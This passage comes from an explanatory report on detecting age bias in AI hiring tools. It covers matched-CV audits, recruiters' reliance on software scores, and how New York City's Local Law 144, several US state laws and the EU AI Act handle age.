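It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system rejected an applicant. A fast rejection is a clue that one did, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case rely on it. But a rejection at two in the morning could come from a simple rule, such as a required licence, that involves no AI. An AI system's rejection may also not reach the applicant until a recruiter sends out a batch of refusals. Bommasani and colleagues write that correspondence studies "struggle to isolate the effects of intermediary components".

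Comparing employers is more reliable than timing replies. If older applicants' callback rate is 4 percentage points lower than younger applicants' at employers that use the tool, and 3 points lower at similar employers that don't, the tool may be responsible for about 1 point. But employers that buy screening software may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as by receiving far more applications. Testing the same employers before and after they switch the tool on would be better still, if the auditor can find out when that happens.

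Application sites usually forbid false information in their terms of service. Researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles challenged the main American anti-hacking law in Sandvig v. Barr (2020). A federal court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a website's terms isn't by itself a crime under that law. The site can still close the accounts, and the company might sue for breach of contract. A university's ethics board will also ask why the deception is necessary.

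An audit takes up the time of recruiters who never agreed to take part. With 1,140 pairs, the number calculated earlier as necessary to detect a 2-point gap, it sends out 2,280 CVs. At two minutes each, they take 76 hours to read, though only about four minutes per employer if each gets one pair. A fictitious applicant who makes a shortlist of twenty may also displace a real one, so the auditor should decline any invitation the same day. Fetch, one of the three Workday features in the lawsuit, brings up past applicants for recruiters to reconsider, so a fictitious one could keep reappearing until somebody deletes the record.

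A cooperating employer removes most of these difficulties because it knows which features are on, can see the score, and can delete the fictitious applicants afterwards. However, employers who volunteer may be the ones most confident of passing an audit.

Vendors could answer questions about their screening tools for many employers at once. Workday acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Without that consent, its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. A regulator with the power to demand such records wouldn't need fictitious applicants to learn who was scored, though it might still want them to test whether a date on an application changed the score. New York City instead requires employers to commission bias audits,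 which depend on the data the employer or vendor supplies.

### Do recruiters follow the recommendation?

Workday says that people at each employer make the decisions. A biased score would harm nobody if those people ignored the software, but if they always followed it, the gap in interviews would match the gap in recommendations.

Suppose a tool recommends 60% of younger applicants and 45% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.75. A recruiter then interviews 30% of the recommended applicants and 5% of the others, regardless of age. As a result, 20% of younger applicants and about 16% of older ones get an interview, a ratio of 0.81. Most of the tool's bias carries over to the interview stage, even though the recruiter treats applicants with the same recommendation equally.

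Experiments suggest that people follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants who had no AI, or one with no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they had a low opinion of the AI's advice.

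The experiment tested race, not age, and the recommendations came from a simulation rather than a commercial product. People who hire for a living may also behave differently from the participants. Their greater experience might make them less likely to follow the software's recommendations, but having hundreds of CVs to get through might make them more likely to. Recruiters who already doubt that older people can learn new tasks might easily accept a low score for a 61-year-old.

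Field evidence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies in which following an algorithm led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people using algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than those judging alone. They also cite research in which recruiters who had fewer applications to read shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking 18 to 31% of the time. The average pymetrics job received 2,404 applications, so recruiters are unlikely to read that far down.

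An auditor can measure how a screening tool's scores affect the age gap in recruiters' invitations at a cooperating employer. The auditor gives one group of recruiters matched CVs with the tool's real scores and another group the same CVs without the scores. If the age gap in invitations is 3 percentage points without scores and 7 with them, showing the scores added 4 points. The software's defenders would have to explain those 4 points, and the employer would still have to address the 3-point gap that exists without the scores.

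## Do required bias audits of hiring tools cover age?

New York City makes employers audit their hiring software every year, but the required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. California, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut have newer rules on AI in hiring, and none requires a test for age bias. The European Union's AI Act requires vendors to look for age bias, but EU bodies have agreed to delay the Act.

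### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

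The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the output as one of several equally weighted factors doesn't need an audit.

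For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. In the rule's example, the tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. These categories come from a form that employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC, and age isn't one of them.

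Here is an invented tool that screens 1,000 people:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required in the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40.0% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Women | 500 | 195 | 39.0% | 0.98 | Yes |
| Under 40 | 600 | 315 | 52.5% | 1.00 | No |
| 40 and over | 400 | 80 | 20.0% | 0.38 | No |

If the figures for race and ethnicity were also level, the published audit would look excellent and the employer would have complied fully, even though the tool advances older applicants well under half as often as younger ones.

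An auditor may add age, because under the law an audit "shall include but not be limited to" the listed categories. But employers have little reason to ask for it, since the law doesn't reward them for doing so and a published ratio of 0.38 could be used against them in an age discrimination lawsuit.

### What the ratio can hide

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to set a cut-off. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Few employers interview half their applicants, so the audit may be based on a cut-off that nobody uses.

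In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by one point, the impact ratio falls from about 0.92 with a cut-off at the median to 0.79 with one 20 points higher. The audit would report 0.92 in both cases.

The rule doesn't require a significance test either. In its example of a "culture fit" score, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, based on only 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. If two more had done so, the ratio would have been 0.56. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

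*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the audits measure only that kind of bias. A tool that marked women down for being women could still have an impact ratio of 1 if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. Comparing the tool's scores for a matched pair of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex would reveal the bias.

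New York City's law also doesn't require employers to take any specific action after a bad audit result, according to the city's guidance, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### How the city has enforced its law

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's department had found one.

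The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Any law that relies on disclosure has this weakness, because an employer that breaks it by posting nothing looks, from the outside, the same as one that doesn't use such a tool.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still not cover age.

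### Testing, credit and bans

Laws on AI in hiring can require testing, let a court take testing into account, or ban discrimination and leave employers to work out how to avoid it. The table shows what each law does about age.

| Law | Must anyone test for age bias? | Does the law treat testing as evidence? | Does the law itself ban age discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | No | No, other laws do |
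| California, 2025 regulations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No | No | Yes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | No | No, other laws do |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the vendor, once the duty applies | No | No, other laws do |

### California and Connecticut

California's regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes them as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to AI. Age is one of the traits that law protects, according to the Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024).

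Lawyers have described the testing provision in conflicting ways. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, say the rules "require anti-bias testing". Fox Rothschild's *Employment discrimination using AI is still discrimination* (2025), which follows the wording more closely, says that a bias audit can help an employer and describes the provision as covering what evidence is relevant to a claim or defence. The second reading looks right. An employer doesn't break the regulations just by never testing its screener, but it has less evidence to offer in court if a 58-year-old sues.

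California employers must also keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). An expert would need that kind of data to rerun a rejected applicant's CV with a different graduation year.

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), better known as SB 5, an employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by saying it used an automated tool. Age is a protected trait in the state. A court or the state's human rights commission "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, efficacy, recency and scope, the results, and the employer's response to them. These provisions took effect on October 1, 2026.

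The word "may" leaves the court to decide how much weight to give the evidence, so a clean audit is not guaranteed to protect the employer. The list also means a test can count against the employer. An employer that found an age gap in 2026 and kept the tool unchanged would have to explain both the results and its failure to act on them.

From October 1, 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants, before a decision, the trade name of the tool, which personal data it analyses and how it assesses them. Only the state attorney general can enforce these notice rules.

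### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois has no separate audit law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, summarises HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, as a ban on using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The amendment explicitly bars only one proxy for a protected trait, the zip code, and doesn't mention graduation years.

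An Illinois employer that tested only pairs of applicants with equal experience would miss a rule like the 15-year limit on experience. Because the law refers to effect, the rule's impact on older applicants could still put the employer in breach.

Colorado went further than any other state with its 2024 law, SB 24-205, which would have required employers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April. The governor signed a scaled-back replacement on May 14.

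The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no duty to test and doesn't mention age. Some accounts, including Mills's, still attribute a "reasonable care" standard to it, but the text has none. Employers have to do the following instead:

- tell applicants that they use an automated tool
- explain the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision
- on request, name the tool, its version and its developer, so far as the developer has supplied that information
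- let a rejected applicant correct factual errors in the data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision

The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

Discrimination claims still fall under Colorado's existing law, which covers age. A court must assign the employer and the vendor their own shares of the fault, and a contract can't make one pay for the other's discrimination. This gives vendors a reason to test their tools even though they aren't required to.

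Colorado's law exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to read, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. A model that writes a lukewarm summary of a 61-year-old applicant may therefore be exempt, depending on whether the summary counts as such an inference.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, as Yashwant and colleagues note. Article 10 requires vendors of these systems to examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This duty covers age because the Employment Equality Directive prohibits age discrimination at work. The Act's preamble also lists "certain age groups" among the people whom recruitment software may disadvantage.

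This is the only one of the six laws that requires looking for age bias, but it is much vaguer than New York's law. It does not require an impact ratio, and most vendors of hiring systems can certify their own compliance.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act. The European Commission had proposed a start no later than December 2, 2027 for these systems. The agreement has no legal force until the EU formally adopts it, so the amended Act is a more reliable source for the start date than older guides.

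### Employers seldom know how old applicants are

An employer that wanted to add age to its audit would usually lack the data. It may ask applicants for their sex and race on an optional form, but asking about age can lead to lawsuits. Connecticut bars employers from asking for an applicant's age, birth date or graduation dates on an initial application, with narrow exceptions. Such a ban protects older applicants from a biased recruiter but makes it harder to tell whether the software is biased. The plaintiffs suing Workday have run into the same lack of data.

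Payroll data don't help much, because they cover only the people who got the job. Suppose 3,000 people apply and the employer hires 60, of whom 12 are 40 or over. If 600 of the applicants were 40 or over, the employer hired 2% of each age group. If 1,000 were, it hired 1.2% of the older applicants and 2.4% of the younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.5. The employer can't tell from payroll data which is true.

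Auditors could estimate ages from graduation dates, but New York City's guidance says that they can't use inferred demographic data. The guidance is about the required categories, and it is unclear whether the restriction also applies to an extra row for age. An employer could also survey applicants after the decision, though people who had just been rejected might not reply.

### What matched CVs could supply

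A correspondence study avoids the problem of missing ages, but what its results are worth depends on the law.

In New York City, an employer can use test data instead of real records in the required audit only if there aren't enough records for a statistically significant one. But any employer could publish an age test alongside that audit. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 100 younger and 80 older applicants from 1,000 matched pairs, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8 without anyone asking a real person's age. The summary should say that this ratio describes the auditor's CVs. The city requires only an explanation of where test data came from, and a vendor could easily write CVs that its tool handles well.

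In California and Connecticut, the study would be evidence of the employer's efforts to avoid discrimination, and Connecticut's list of factors is a fair guide to designing it. For recency, the employer could rerun the pairs whenever the vendor changes the model. For scope, it could test several ages and jobs, with both equal and age-typical experience. To show a response, it would record what it changed after finding a gap, then test again. A single run of fifty pairs, all with equal experience, would not satisfy any of these factors.

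Illinois and Colorado give employers no explicit credit for testing, so the main benefit to an employer is an early warning of bias. In Colorado, a rejected applicant who learns the tool's name and version would know what to test. If the tool is a publicly available general-purpose model, an expert could run matched pairs on that version, but the results would be weaker evidence without the employer's prompt.

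Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, designed their matched-CV method partly with the EU's AI Act in mind. The method labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail" against two thresholds, a strict one for researchers and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. Reporting both together is honest, but a vendor could show a customer only the relaxed result and so present a warning as a pass. Yashwant and colleagues calibrated the thresholds to the American four-fifths guideline, which doesn't cover age and has no special standing in EU law.
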